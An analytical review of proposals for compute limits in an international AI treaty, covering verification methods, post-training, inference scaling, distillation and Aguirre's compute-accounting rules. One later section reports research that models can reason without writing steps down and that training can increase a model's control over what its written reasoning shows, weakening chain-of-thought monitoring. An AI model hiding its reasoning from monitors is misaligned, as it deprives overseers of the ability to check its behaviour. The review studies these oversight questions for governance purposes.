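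The entry is probably too broad, because even a spelling checker that cleans up a training set in a sense improves another AI system. ControlAI's summary of the regulator's powers uses the narrower phrase "autonomous self-improvement", which would leave out work that people direct. Under either wording, an inspector would have to know what a model's output was for, and licences for total compute or speed don't provide that information.

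### Verifying that nobody is running a large training run

Scher and Thiergart wrote for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which published its own treaty draft a year later. They ask how the United States and China could check each other's compliance when either might use all the resources of a state to cheat. They organise their answer around three policy goals: locating AI chips, verifying that known chips are not carrying out a large training run, and verifying that model evaluations are genuine.

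They do not argue that these are the best goals. Ideally, they write, an agreement might restrict dangerous development and deployment on the basis of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe. But nobody yet understands AI safety well enough to specify what such a case must contain, so they use the size of the pretraining run as a proxy. They chose it because it sometimes indicates how risky a system is, existing law and research already focus on it, and it lets them sort verification methods clearly.

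The last of these reasons supports the study's approach but not the same approach in a treaty. Scher and Thiergart acknowledge this difference and add that international coordination may in future need to focus on inference or post-training. The question was still unsettled in March 2025, when Scholefield and colleagues noted disagreement over whether thresholds should count pretraining alone or include post-training and inference.

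To verify the second goal, inspectors would locate the chips, rule out sites that cannot support a large run, and then check the rest. Scher and Thiergart describe a method they call compute accounting, in which a data centre keeps a register of everything its chips do. Inspectors confirm as much of the register as they can, for instance by re-running some of the work, as Shavit proposed. The data centre complies if the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a violation.

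### Whether the same methods would serve other rules

Scher and Thiergart present their goals as examples whose verification methods could help with many other goals. This is true of some methods, but much less so of those that work only because a pretraining run is large.

Locating the chips is useful under any rule. Scher and Thiergart, like Shavit, would track chips through the supply chain, and they prefer this to searching for secret data centres. Inspectors could start immediately by counting chips and installing cameras. Later, chips could instead prove their location by how quickly they respond to servers around the world, though anyone who extracted a chip's secret key could fake its response.

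The second step, setting small sites aside, works only if the training in question needs a large site. Scher and Thiergart already doubt how many sites they could exclude, because improvements in distributed training might let several clusters of around 5,000 chips work as one. For post-training, hardly any site would be small enough to exclude, since one server with eight H100s could complete the 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP fine-tuning run in 21 hours at full speed.

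Compute accounting has the same difficulty. The 10,000-chip data centre described above has 7.2 million chip-hours in a month, enough for 2.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Inspectors must account for at least 61% of those hours if the limit is 10²⁵ FLOP, and 99.6% if it is 10²³ FLOP, the figure that Koopmanschap and Barten list for post-training in the institute's later draft. To rule out the small fine-tuning run, they would have to account for 99.998%. The required share also rises over longer periods, because a developer could combine the unexplained hours into one long run. Over a year, inspectors would have to account for 97% of the hours even with the 10²⁵ limit.

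Scher and Thiergart are most hopeful about limits on bandwidth, the rate at which data can pass between groups of chips. In their example, 128 chips have fast connections to each other but only a slow connection to anything outside. The slow connection can carry text, but it cannot carry gradients, the numbers used to update each parameter, fast enough for training. Inspectors would need physical access to the equipment but not access to the developer's code.

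Arithmetic for the 100-billion-parameter model shows why this could work. At full speed, 128 H100s generate about 630,000 tokens a second, which at four bytes per token requires a link of about 2.5 megabytes a second. A full set of gradients at two bytes per parameter is 200 gigabytes and would take 22 hours to cross that link, so ten thousand updates would take 25 years. Developers can compress gradients or exchange them less often, so the link would slow training less than these figures suggest. Scher and Thiergart count progress in distributed training among the main threats to verification.

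This design does not prevent training inside a group. The same 128 chips could finish the fine-tuning run in 79 minutes and reach 10²³ FLOP in nine days. Rollouts are text, so they could leave through the slow link as answers to customers do. The link would still somewhat slow an RL run spread over many groups, because each group has to receive the updated parameters, another 200 gigabytes, before it can generate rollouts from the new version. The limit would not hinder distillation, because the teacher never changes and only its text has to leave.

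Other methods apply better to fine-tuning and inference because they examine the computation itself. One is the Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantee, a secure processor attached to an AI chip. It could save copies of the chip's memory, compare them with the work the owner declared, and control which other chips the AI chip communicates with. An enclosure would destroy the chip if it detected tampering. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design and test one version in under two years and then fit it to existing chips. The processor could check declarations of pretraining, fine-tuning or inference if somebody can write software that recognises each.

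The third policy goal is the most useful for post-training, although Scher and Thiergart include it to show that evaluations are genuine. A developer would run the model in a trusted execution environment, a protected part of the hardware that runs only code both sides have approved. Inspectors could then confirm that the evaluated parameters match the deployed ones. Any later fine-tuning would change the parameters, so they would no longer match, however little computation the developer had used. Inspectors would have to evaluate the model again to find out whether the change was dangerous. Scher and Thiergart also warn that current chips may not withstand an attack by a state, and that evaluations themselves are at an early stage.

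They call monitoring inference critical to many policy goals, including any rule that a deployed system must keep to its safety case. It is difficult because inspectors must know about every running copy of the model. They find it promising to guard the parameters so well that no copy can leave a particular data centre, and then to watch that data centre closely. They also suggest designing AI systems to refuse work that would violate an international agreement. This could cover the coding agents and research assistants that a count of training FLOP misses. They expect designing such refusals to be feasible for the systems of 2024 after a few years of research, but perhaps extremely difficult for much more capable ones. Neither approach would do much about a model whose developer had already published the parameters, since anyone could run a copy elsewhere and train it to stop refusing.

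## Reasoning models and the case against counting only pretraining

OpenAI announced o1 in September 2024 with a two-part chart of its scores on AIME, a difficult mathematics exam. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) reproduces the chart. Scores rose both as OpenAI put more compute into reinforcement learning and as the finished model used more compute on each problem, and neither improvement required a larger pretraining run.

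The Chinese company DeepSeek released its reasoning model, R1, about four months later. It also published details of its training recipe, which used reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program could check (Raschka, 2026, *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs*). *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) cites this quick replication as a sign of how hard it is to stop outsiders from reproducing an advance.

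OpenAI had expected the change for longer. In *An Alien Mind*, its chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), writes that in mid-2023 the company saw the first results that made it confident it could scale up this kind of training. Miotti and Wasil published their compute cap some months later.

Reasoning models use more computation in training, in answering, and when developers train other models on their output. A treaty can cover the extra reinforcement learning by counting post-training toward its training limit. That limit cannot cover longer answers, because developers use that computation after training has ended. The treaty covers the computation used to generate training data only if it requires developers to disclose where their data came from.

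### More reinforcement learning

The best published evidence on RL comes from pretraining loss, often expressed as perplexity, which measures how well a base model predicts text it has not seen before. Lower loss is better. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's loss figures in December 2026, two weeks after OpenAI published its own. Kaplan points out that loss does not depend on RL. If two models have the same loss but different abilities, something after pretraining made the difference.

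oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of Kaplan's post, lists several such models with their scores on a capability index:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5, OpenAI's attempt at a larger model, scored ten points higher than GPT-4o, while o1 scored more than fifteen points higher with no improvement in loss. The effect was smaller for Anthropic's models. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the gain from GPT-4o to o3 to RL. The scores probably overstate the effect of RL alone, since reasoning models also use more computation per question during testing.

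The gains from RL are better documented than the compute it used. *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, estimates that OpenAI very likely trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5 because it focused on scaling up post-training on a smaller model. Epoch AI calls the exact numbers uncertain, so we can't tell from the comparison how GPT-5's compute was divided between pretraining and post-training. The comparison does show a problem with limits on total training compute, since a threshold set between the two models' totals would have prohibited GPT-4.5 but allowed its successor.

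Other estimates compare how much progress each stage produced. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a post on his blog Don't Worry About the Vase, Zvi Mowshowitz reads OpenAI's loss figures as evidence that its progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the move to reasoning models. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, had similar loss. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov examined open-weight reasoning models, whose parameters anyone can download. Among models with equally good pretraining, capability rose 52% as fast as it did at the open-weight frontier, with a 95% confidence interval of 35% to 75%. On that estimate, roughly half the progress came from outside pretraining.

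### Longer answers

OpenAI demonstrated o3 using 10,000 times as much computation as o1-mini, its smallest reasoning model, and performance was still rising. The company began charging ten times as much for access to the version that used the most inference. By July 2026, according to Raschka, OpenAI was selling the GPT-5.6 models in three sizes, each with five or six settings for how much effort to put into an answer. A training threshold applies equally to every setting of a model, although the model's capabilities differ between settings.

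Ord gives a rule of thumb for comparing the two uses of compute, in orders of magnitude (factors of ten):

effective orders of magnitude = orders of pretraining + 0.7 × orders of inference.

Suppose a model pretrained with 10²⁴ FLOP uses 10,000 times the normal computation on a task. The rule gives 24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8, so the model should perform roughly like one pretrained with 10²⁷ FLOP. Its pretraining compute would still be ten times below the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ for general-purpose models with systemic risk, and a hundred times below the American threshold, which was 10²⁶.

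*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) gives similar exchange rates. It estimates that using 100 to 1,000 times more inference can usually cut training compute by a factor of about 100, after which performance levels off. Mathematics and coding are exceptions because a program can often check the answers. There, 100,000 to a million times more inference can cut training compute by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000. In one experiment the paper cites, a model made many attempts at each problem and kept the best, and making ten times as many attempts improved performance as much as using five times the training compute. This is almost exactly Ord's rate, since 10 to the power of 0.7 is about 5.

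More inference can make up for less pretraining only up to a point. Ord doubts that a GPT-4-level model could make good use of 100,000 times the usual inference, because most techniques reach a plateau. RL can raise the plateau by teaching a model to reason productively for longer. A treaty that limited RL would therefore also limit what developers could gain from longer answers, even if it did not mention inference.

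### Training on a model's own output

A reasoning model can write thousands of proofs or programs, and the developer can keep the ones that pass a check and train the next model on them. Ord thinks this could get around a shortage of good human-written text. If developers use the data only to pretrain a larger model, pretraining compute starts growing again, and thresholds based on it work much as before.

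Repeating the cycle could have a larger effect. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go from scratch, began with a model that suggested moves without looking ahead. DeepMind then had the model play 25,000 games against itself, using a search program that called the model thousands of times to look ahead. The search improved its play but took far more computation. DeepMind trained the model to predict the moves the search would choose, so that it suggested better moves on its own, and then combined the improved model with search again. After 40 days of repeating these steps, the model with search had a rating of 5,185, compared with the low 3,000s for the best human players. Without search, the model still had a rating of 3,055, about the level of a human professional.

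Ord does not claim that language models can repeat this. The process might stall early, take too long or work only where answers are easy to check. If it did work, a definition of covered training that excluded generated data would miss much of what went into building the model.

Outsiders can use the same method on someone else's model. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published in November 2026, treats unauthorised training on a model's output as a safety problem. The company's defences include protecting the exact text of its models' reasoning.

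### Whether pretraining had stopped working

Caputo and Ord both wrote in early 2025, when many people in the industry thought that pretraining had reached a limit. Caputo argues that AI laws use compute thresholds and chip controls because lawmakers assume that developers make models more capable by scaling up pretraining. But scaling up pretraining now produces smaller gains, and developers are finding other ways to make progress. Caputo concludes that the laws will miss new sources of danger while covering some large models that are no longer at the frontier.

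Much of the evidence for the second step was secondhand. News reports described OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as disappointed with their latest large runs, and several prominent researchers blamed a shortage of data. Caputo cites an estimate that the world has about 300 trillion tokens of usable text, against about 15 trillion used to train a leading model, which suggests that high-quality text was running out before text in general. Ord infers the same from court documents about Meta, whose Llama 3 team trained on LibGen, a collection of pirated books, because it could not match GPT-4 without them.

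Caputo also predicted that if pretraining hit a ceiling, smaller companies would catch up with the leaders as chips became cheaper, and regulators would have many more developers to watch. Caputo called the level they would all reach the "pretraining frontier". Caputo added that the existing thresholds would keep working if progress stopped altogether or if developers overcame the data shortage.

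The second condition seems to have arisen in 2026. OpenAI published the perplexity of 13 base models, measured on held-out code from its own codebase. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham 2026), written for the evaluation group METR, fits two straight lines to the data. The logarithm of perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) treats the figures as evidence from inside a closed laboratory for the title's claim. Ord suspects that OpenAI's method of measuring loss may have produced the shape of the graph. Mowshowitz thinks this unlikely, but notes that OpenAI acknowledges having little held-out data.

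Caputo's second step therefore describes OpenAI's experience fairly well from 2023 to 2025 but badly in 2026. The case for counting post-training still holds even if pretraining continues, because it depends only on a developer being able to make large gains without more pretraining, and GPT-4o and o1 are enough to show that.

### Counting work done after pretraining

Pistillo and Villalobos want to keep training thresholds but stop developers from getting around them. In their simplest case, a developer pretrains a model to just below the threshold and does the rest of the training as "fine-tuning". President Biden's executive order did not specify whether such fine-tuning counted toward its threshold.

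Adding all fine-tuning to the total would close the gap, but Pistillo and Villalobos think it would cover too much. In December 2024, the website Hugging Face hosted more than a million models, including over 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama. Most fine-tuning uses less than 1% of the original compute, and some of it makes models safer. Pistillo and Villalobos would instead count fine-tuning only when it exceeds 15% of the original training compute, in one round or in total over several. For a model at the executive order's threshold, they expected fine-tuning on that scale to cost about $15 million, which few small organisations could afford.

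The 15% comes from the relationship between compute and loss in DeepMind's Chinchilla paper. Loss there varied by about 1%, so Pistillo and Villalobos looked for a 2% fall, which is unlikely to be chance. If loss falls with compute raised to the power of 0.15, the developer needs

0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144

times the original compute, an increase of 14.4%, which they round up. This is a sensible test for disguised pretraining. It is a poor one for RL, which made o1 far more capable than GPT-4o without lowering the loss. Pistillo and Villalobos themselves cite a fine-tuning method that greatly improved performance with 0.1% to 1% of the pretraining compute.

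They also do not specify whether rollouts count as fine-tuning compute. Suppose the limit is 10²⁵ FLOP, and a developer uses 9 × 10²⁴ for pretraining and 2 × 10²⁴ for RL. A regulator who counted all the RL compute would find that it equals 22% of the pretraining compute and add it, giving a total of 1.1 × 10²⁵, which exceeds the limit. But if the RL compute was divided as it was in the customer-service experiment, only about 2.3 × 10²³ FLOP went to updating the parameters. A regulator who counted only the updates would find that they equal 2.6% of the pretraining compute, disregard them, and record the model as legal.

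For models that learn from other models, Pistillo and Villalobos suggest lowering the threshold about tenfold, to 10²⁵ FLOP in the United States and 10²⁴ in the EU. A regulator could instead cover any such "student" model whose teacher exceeded the normal threshold. That would include students of "incognito" teachers, which developers train but never release. The teacher rule is easier to defend because the compute savings from distillation vary so much. One set of distilled models matched ordinary ones with 60% less compute, a factor of 2.5, while MiniMA's developers reported a factor of 50. Either rule would need to set a minimum amount of model-written training data, since text collected from the internet now contains some.

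Developers can also enlarge a trained model by adding new parameters and training it further, which Pistillo and Villalobos call model expansion. This takes 20% to 76% less compute than training a new model from scratch. They would lower the American threshold from 10²⁶ FLOP to 5 × 10²⁵ for expanded models, or to 2 × 10²⁵ to allow for the largest reduction. They don't give a rule for developers who combine techniques. Multiplying the discounts for distillation and expansion would lower the threshold to 5 × 10²⁴. A regulator would need a detailed history of the model to know which discounts applied.

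Domestic laws already count post-training in different ways. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. Pistillo and Villalobos quote a recital that includes synthetic data generation and fine-tuning before deployment in this total, though Caputo thought it covered only pretraining. Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a company that modifies another developer's model takes on a provider's duties if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. Pistillo and Villalobos proposed 15%. California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, counts the original training run and later fine-tuning, RL and other material modifications toward a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. The earlier SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have counted fine-tuning only if the starting model was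 already above the threshold.

### Counting inference

Caputo considers a broader rule under which a regulator would count all the compute used to develop and deploy a model. Cloud companies would track inference compute and report when it exceeded the model's training compute by a set amount, unless the customer was trusted or had permission.

Popular products would trigger a reporting requirement based on inference compute. The 100-billion-parameter model in the earlier examples took 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP to pretrain, and 10,000 H100s running at full speed would use that much on inference in a week. Ord writes that total deployment compute apparently exceeds training compute for most commercial frontier systems. Regulators would therefore receive reports about nearly every successful model and would have to find out what its customers were doing. Caputo admits that this would be more intrusive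 than watching for large training runs, and that someone might reach a dangerous capability without using an unusual amount of compute.

Pistillo and Villalobos measure the compute used for each request, so the number of requests a model receives doesn't matter. They propose comparing this figure with a baseline, converting the excess into an equivalent amount of training compute, and adding that to the total. In their example, a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP has a baseline of about 10¹¹ FLOP per request, but its developer uses 10¹⁵. They describe the increase as three orders of magnitude, although it is four, and treat the result as equivalent to 10²⁶ FLOP of training. The model would then exceed the EU threshold.

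The 10¹¹ FLOP baseline is a bigger problem than the slip. By the 6N approximation, a developer could use 10²⁴ FLOP to train a 100-billion-parameter model on 1.7 trillion tokens. That model needs 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP to write one token, which is more than the baseline, and an ordinary 1,000-token answer would exceed the baseline by more than three orders of magnitude. Taken literally, the rule would count almost every chatbot of that size as a 10²⁶ FLOP model. A workable version would have to define an answer of normal length and use one conversion rate for mathematics and code and another for everything else. Pistillo and Villalobos expect enforcement to be difficult for mathematics and code, where smaller models, of which there are hundreds, could cross the threshold.

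Ord objects to including inference compute in a threshold at all. Existing thresholds separate models that might be dangerous from those that are not, so a regulator can examine the model alone. A threshold that includes inference depends on what each user does with the model, so the same copy could go from legal to illegal within a day.

As an alternative, Ord tentatively suggests covering models with more than 10²⁶ FLOP of pretraining, as well as models above a lower threshold, perhaps 10²⁴, that developers have trained to benefit from long reasoning. Inspectors could apply this rule before release, without monitoring users. Ord worries about the added complexity and the loss of bright lines. Raschka observes that reasoning has become a standard part of new releases, so the lower threshold would apply to almost every new general-purpose model. That makes the two-part rule close to a single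 threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP, the level in Miotti and Wasil's moratorium.

The shift towards inference has some advantages for a regulator. A developer who needs 100 times the computation for each task can run only one hundredth as many tasks on the same chips, so a powerful new model would spread more slowly. Stolen or published parameters would also be less useful to anyone without the chips to run them. But a search for very large data centres would find less of the computation, because inference is easy to spread between sites.

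If developers instead use the extra inference during training, outsiders may not know how capable the best models are. Ord recommends requiring developers to disclose their current capabilities and their immediate plans for increasing them, neither of which a FLOP count would reveal.

### What pretraining still determines

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) argues that the many techniques in modern AI are mostly "harnessing" intelligence that comes from training a model to predict a very large amount of data. On this view, RL taught o1 to use abilities that GPT-4o's pretraining had already produced, and a better base model would give RL more to work with. tmychow, in *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*, cites open-source results in which RL works much better on models with more pretraining compute. If that holds generally, a limit on pretraining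 also holds back every later stage.

There is also a safety argument for watching pretraining in particular. Reasoning models usually write out their steps in a chain of thought, which developers read to check what a model is doing. This check fails if the model can do the difficult part without writing it down. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), by Jeffrey Wang and colleagues, found that models with lower base-model perplexity reasoned better without written steps, and that some architecture changes had the same effect. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects further evidence of a strong correlation between lower perplexity and better reasoning without written steps.

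Wang and colleagues found a different problem with post-training, which is that RL and training on model-generated data can increase a model's control over what its written reasoning shows. They call both of their measures imperfect proxies for how well people can monitor a model. Still, the results are a reason to limit pretraining and post-training together. A treaty that limited only pretraining would slow the growth of unwritten reasoning but encourage developers to do more of the training that can make written reasoning less trustworthy.

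Pachocki proposed that developers adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and cross each one only when they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Kaplan agrees that loss is useful for forecasting but sees drawbacks in using it as a limit. In oaoage's summary, loss does not capture the gains from RL, developers can change the measured loss by changing how they train or test, and a limit could push work towards RL, which may be more dangerous. According to Lorica, Anthropic also warned that developers could use the delay before crossing a limit to find better training methods.

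If, as Ivanov estimates, capability keeps rising 52% as fast when perplexity stays fixed, then a limit on pretraining that capped perplexity would at most roughly halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure that this trend among open-weight models would apply to the leading companies, especially once a cap gave them a strong reason to focus on post-training and inference.

A treaty limit in FLOP would also let developers keep improving pretraining. Mowshowitz quotes a METR employee, speaking personally, who would rather base limits on perplexity than on compute because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using compute more efficiently. A developer who stayed at 10²⁵ FLOP could still lower the loss with better data and algorithms, then apply more RL to the improved model.

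## Early 2025: counting every contributing computation and capping speed

Limits that count only pretraining miss much of what makes a reasoning model capable, and three proposals from the first half of 2025 took different positions on what to count. Anthony Aguirre's March essay, *Keep the Future Human*, proposes counting every computation that contributed to a model, including the work of other models, and capping the speed at which a model runs. It expands an argument from his *Close the Gates to an Inhuman Future* (Aguirre, 2023). The same month, Scholefield and colleagues proposed a treaty that would let government safety institutes decide what to count. In June, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) described a "pause button" that would stop large training runs but set no limit on inference.

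### What Aguirre counts

Aguirre (2025) writes in *How to not build AGI* that auditors can easily count computation, with "relatively little ambiguity once good rules for doing so are developed". The *Appendixes* to *Keep The Future Human* contain an example of such rules.

Under the rules, each output, such as a model's answer to a question, has a "compute causal graph". The graph contains every earlier digital computation whose result, if different, could have changed the output. This includes the computation used to write the answer, train the model and prepare the training data. If another model wrote some of the data, all the computation that went into that model counts too. The tracing stops where a person made a significant change to the input. In doubtful cases, a computation counts unless there is a clear reason to think it had no effect.

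Aguirre defines three quantities from this graph:

- Training Compute is all the computation that went into a model, including data preparation and fine-tuning.
- Output Compute is all the computation behind one output, including the Training Compute of every model involved.
- Inference Compute Rate is the computation used to produce the next output in a series, divided by the time it took.

A fine-tuned model therefore carries the total of the model it started from, plus the fine-tuning and any computation used to prepare the examples.

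All the computation used in reinforcement learning counts, including every rollout, even those discarded. If a discarded rollout had produced a different result, the software might have kept it and so changed the model. This rule gives the larger of the two totals for the customer-service experiment described earlier.

The one exemption is for models that a developer trains and then discards on the basis of human judgement, which don't count towards the total of the model that remains. If a program makes the choice, the discarded models apparently do count. This fits Aguirre's main worry, a cycle of AI systems improving one another with less and less human involvement. But a developer could probably claim the exemption by having an employee approve the program's choice.

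### A small model with a large teacher

Suppose a company trains a teacher model with a trillion active parameters on 50 trillion tokens. The company then uses the teacher to generate a trillion tokens of text and trains a student model with 10 billion parameters on that text.

| Computation | Calculation | FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Training the teacher | 6 × 10¹² × 5 × 10¹³ | 3 × 10²⁶ |
| Writing the text | 2 × 10¹² × 10¹² | 2 × 10²⁴ |
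| Training the student | 6 × 10¹⁰ × 10¹² | 6 × 10²² |
| Student's Training Compute under Aguirre's rule | | about 3.02 × 10²⁶ |

Most drafts would put the student model at 6 × 10²² FLOP, which a hundred H100s could complete in a week at full speed. Aguirre's figure is about 5,000 times higher.

The rule closes the distillation loophole, since no student can have a lower total than its teacher. A developer could not train a prohibited model in secret and then sell a small copy of it as a legal product. Pistillo and Villalobos had suggested lowering the threshold about tenfold for students, which, unlike Aguirre's rule, requires guessing how much computation distillation saves.

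Counting a teacher's compute toward its student's total makes the total a poor guide to capability. The student is probably a good deal weaker than its teacher but has a slightly higher total. A student of two unrelated teachers, each trained with 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, would have a total above 1.2 × 10²⁷, which exceeds Aguirre's limit even though both teachers are legal.

### The two caps

Aguirre would prohibit models above 10²⁷ FLOP, or above 10²⁰ FLOP/s when running, until an international agreement raised the caps. The lower tier starts at 10²⁵ FLOP or 10¹⁸ FLOP/s.

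| | Total compute | Speed | Speed in H100-equivalents | Time to reach the total at that speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting and permission required | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10¹⁸ FLOP/s | about 1,010 | 116 days |
| Prohibited | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁰ FLOP/s | about 101,000 | 116 days |

Dividing 10²⁰ operations a second by an H100's 9.9 × 10¹⁴ gives about 101,000 H100s. At 10²⁰ operations a second, 10²⁷ operations take 10⁷ seconds, or about 116 days. At a more realistic 40% of full speed, they take about 289 days.

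Koopmanschap and Barten classify the lower tier as licensing. Aguirre's text requires developers to report the total compute and speed of any model above either lower threshold. The owner of any cluster with fast networking that is capable of 10¹⁸ FLOP/s also needs regular permission from a remote "governor", who receives usage data from the chips and can refuse further computation. According to Aguirre, the upper cap on total compute was higher than any existing model had used, so it would not have banned anything on the market.

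*A Narrow Path* limited the speed of data centres, whereas Aguirre limits the speed at which a model produces outputs. Pretraining produces no outputs in this sense, so the cap doesn't clearly apply to it. If it doesn't, a developer with 500,000 H100s could reach 10²⁷ FLOP in 23 days at full speed. In reinforcement learning, a model produces rollouts throughout the run, so a strict reader could apply the cap to the whole run.

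It is also unclear which outputs count together toward the cap. As an approximation, Aguirre equates a model's speed with the speed of the cluster running it. A company that used more than 101,000 H100s to serve one model would then exceed the cap, even if its customers were unrelated. But the essay also says the limit applies to a system of "connected neural networks and other software". On that reading, the cap would restrict only models that work together, and the company could serve any number of separate customers.

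The cap still leaves a lot of room. Aguirre estimates that a model must generate about seven tokens a second to keep up with human thought. The 100-billion-parameter model in the earlier examples needs 1.4 × 10¹² FLOP/s to do this, so a system at the cap could run about 70 million copies at that pace. The cap also doesn't restrict long reasoning. An answer that used 10,000 times the normal computation, or 2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, would take 0.02 seconds at the maximum speed.

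The limit on total compute could restrict some inference, depending on which of two wordings applies. The appendices cap Training Compute, while the essay's main list of provisions caps the total compute that goes into any output. The difference is negligible for a chatbot but matters for agents that work for weeks without human input, because each output becomes part of the history of the next and the total keeps growing. A system trained with 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and running at the speed cap would reach the limit of 10²⁷ FLOP after 58 days. Under the main list's wording, it would then have to stop until a person significantly changed its input.

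### The 2023 version

The idea of a speed cap predates reasoning models. Aguirre proposed limits on both training compute and running speed in November 2023, ten months before OpenAI released o1-preview. In a footnote, he also counted the computation used to prepare data and to create any existing models that served as "ingredients". He explained in another footnote that a developer can build a powerful model with much less new computation by starting from an existing one or using one as a teacher.

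The limit also covered post-training from the start. Aguirre expected that developers under a cap might use half their allowed compute to pretrain a general model and the other half to make it extremely good at a narrower range of tasks.

The 2023 version left the limits as variables, N and M, but gave 10²⁵ FLOP, roughly the computation behind GPT-4, and 10¹⁶ FLOP/s as examples. The 2025 caps are 100 and 10,000 times higher, respectively. The reason for limiting speed also changed. In 2023, Aguirre argued that people cannot stay meaningfully involved in a system that runs much faster than they do. The 2025 version argued that the most capable systems need huge amounts of computation for inference as well as training, and named o3 as an example of expert-level intelligence. Reasoning models may well have influenced that argument, but they can't explain why the speed limit exists, since the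 2023 version already included one.

The older speed figure was also less strict than it seemed. Aguirre estimated that GPT-4 needed between 10¹⁵ and 10¹⁶ FLOP/s to match human text processing, relying partly on a leaked figure of 560 trillion operations per token. That would imply 280 trillion active parameters under the 2N rule. The leaked figure was probably a thousand times too high, with "trillion" written instead of "billion". A cap of 10¹⁶ FLOP/s would have let the 100-billion-parameter model generate text at about 7,000 times the human pace, in one stream or across many copies.

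### Whether anyone could keep the accounts

A developer that trains its own teacher model has most of the records it needs, but one that buys text generated by another company's model usually doesn't know how much computation went into that model. Aguirre therefore proposes phasing the rules in. Developers would at first report good-faith estimates every quarter, and would eventually attach a cryptographically attested total to each output, so that anyone training a student model could read the teacher's total.

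Text loses its label when people copy and paste it, however, and the web is now full of text copied from chatbots. Suppose a pretraining set contains some text from four unrelated models, each trained with 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Read literally, the rule adds all four totals to the new model's own, which brings it to at least 1.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP and puts it over the cap, however small it is. Aguirre surely doesn't intend this, since one of the approximations in the appendices is that a network trained on human-created data has only the training compute that developers customarily report. The cut-off for significant human changes would also exclude text that somebody had properly rewritten, but nobody can check that for billions of web pages. The rule should count a teacher model's compute only if the model supplied more than some minimum share of the data.

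Double counting is easier to avoid. Suppose a company pretrains a base model with 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP and adds 10²⁶ FLOP of RL to make a teacher. It then trains a second copy of the base model on a little of the teacher's text. Adding the two models' totals gives 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, which is over the cap but counts the pretraining twice. The causal graph is a set of computations, so each counts only once, and the correct total is just over 7 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Aguirre's short example for distilled models includes the training of both student and teacher, which could mislead an accountant into counting the shared pretraining twice, so the technical standard would need a rule for this.

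If one teacher model has ten student models, its computation appears in all ten totals. This is harmless for a cap on individual models, but a regulator could not add up the ten totals to find out how much computation a country had used.

Aguirre would have a standards body, initially the American agency NIST, write the detailed rules. Chip manufacturers or other "custodians" would report how much computation their hardware performed, first to a national regulator and later to an international agency as well. The regulator would compare those reports with a register of declared training runs. Aguirre argues that this oversight could be limited to usage data, without direct access to models or training data.

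That may be enough to enforce the speed cap and detect undeclared runs, but not to enforce the recursive rule, because a count of operations doesn't show who wrote the training text. Aguirre's tool for that rule is attested training, in which the hardware produces cryptographic proof of the code, data and amount of computation used to make a model. The proof would show that a developer used a particular file, but an auditor would still have to find out where the file came from.

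The accounts would also need a standard number format. In 2023, Aguirre proposed counting 16-bit operations and converting the rest, since chip speeds can vary tenfold or more with numerical precision. The 2025 text equates 10¹⁸ FLOP/s with about 1,000 H100s or about 100 of NVIDIA's newer B200s. That makes a B200 about ten times as fast as an H100, presumably because the B200's speed is given for a less precise format.

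Aguirre concedes that the caps would not last indefinitely. The essay cites a study of image recognition that found the computation needed for a given level of performance fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. If general models improved at that rate, within five years a run of 10²⁵ FLOP would achieve what once took 10²⁷. The international agency could lower the caps, but they would affect more clusters, including smaller ones. Aguirre also accepts that within a country the scheme "looks a lot like a nationalization of computation", but considers this preferable to a government taking over the most powerful AI software.

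### A pause button for training runs

Al Ramiah and colleagues focus more on how to enforce a limit than on what it covers. They count the calculations in a training run but don't say whether fine-tuning adds to an earlier total or starts a new one. Koopmanschap and Barten later listed the limit in Al Ramiah and colleagues' paper as a prohibition above 10²⁵ FLOP. The earlier paper mentions that number only as a trigger for closer scrutiny and as a figure that regulatory proposals often cite, along with 10²⁰ FLOP/s for clusters. Since Koopmanschap worked on both papers, the later listing probably reflects what the earlier one intended. A ceiling of 10²⁵ FLOP would have been strict, because GPT-4, then two years old, had used about 2 × 10²⁵ by an estimate that Aguirre cites.

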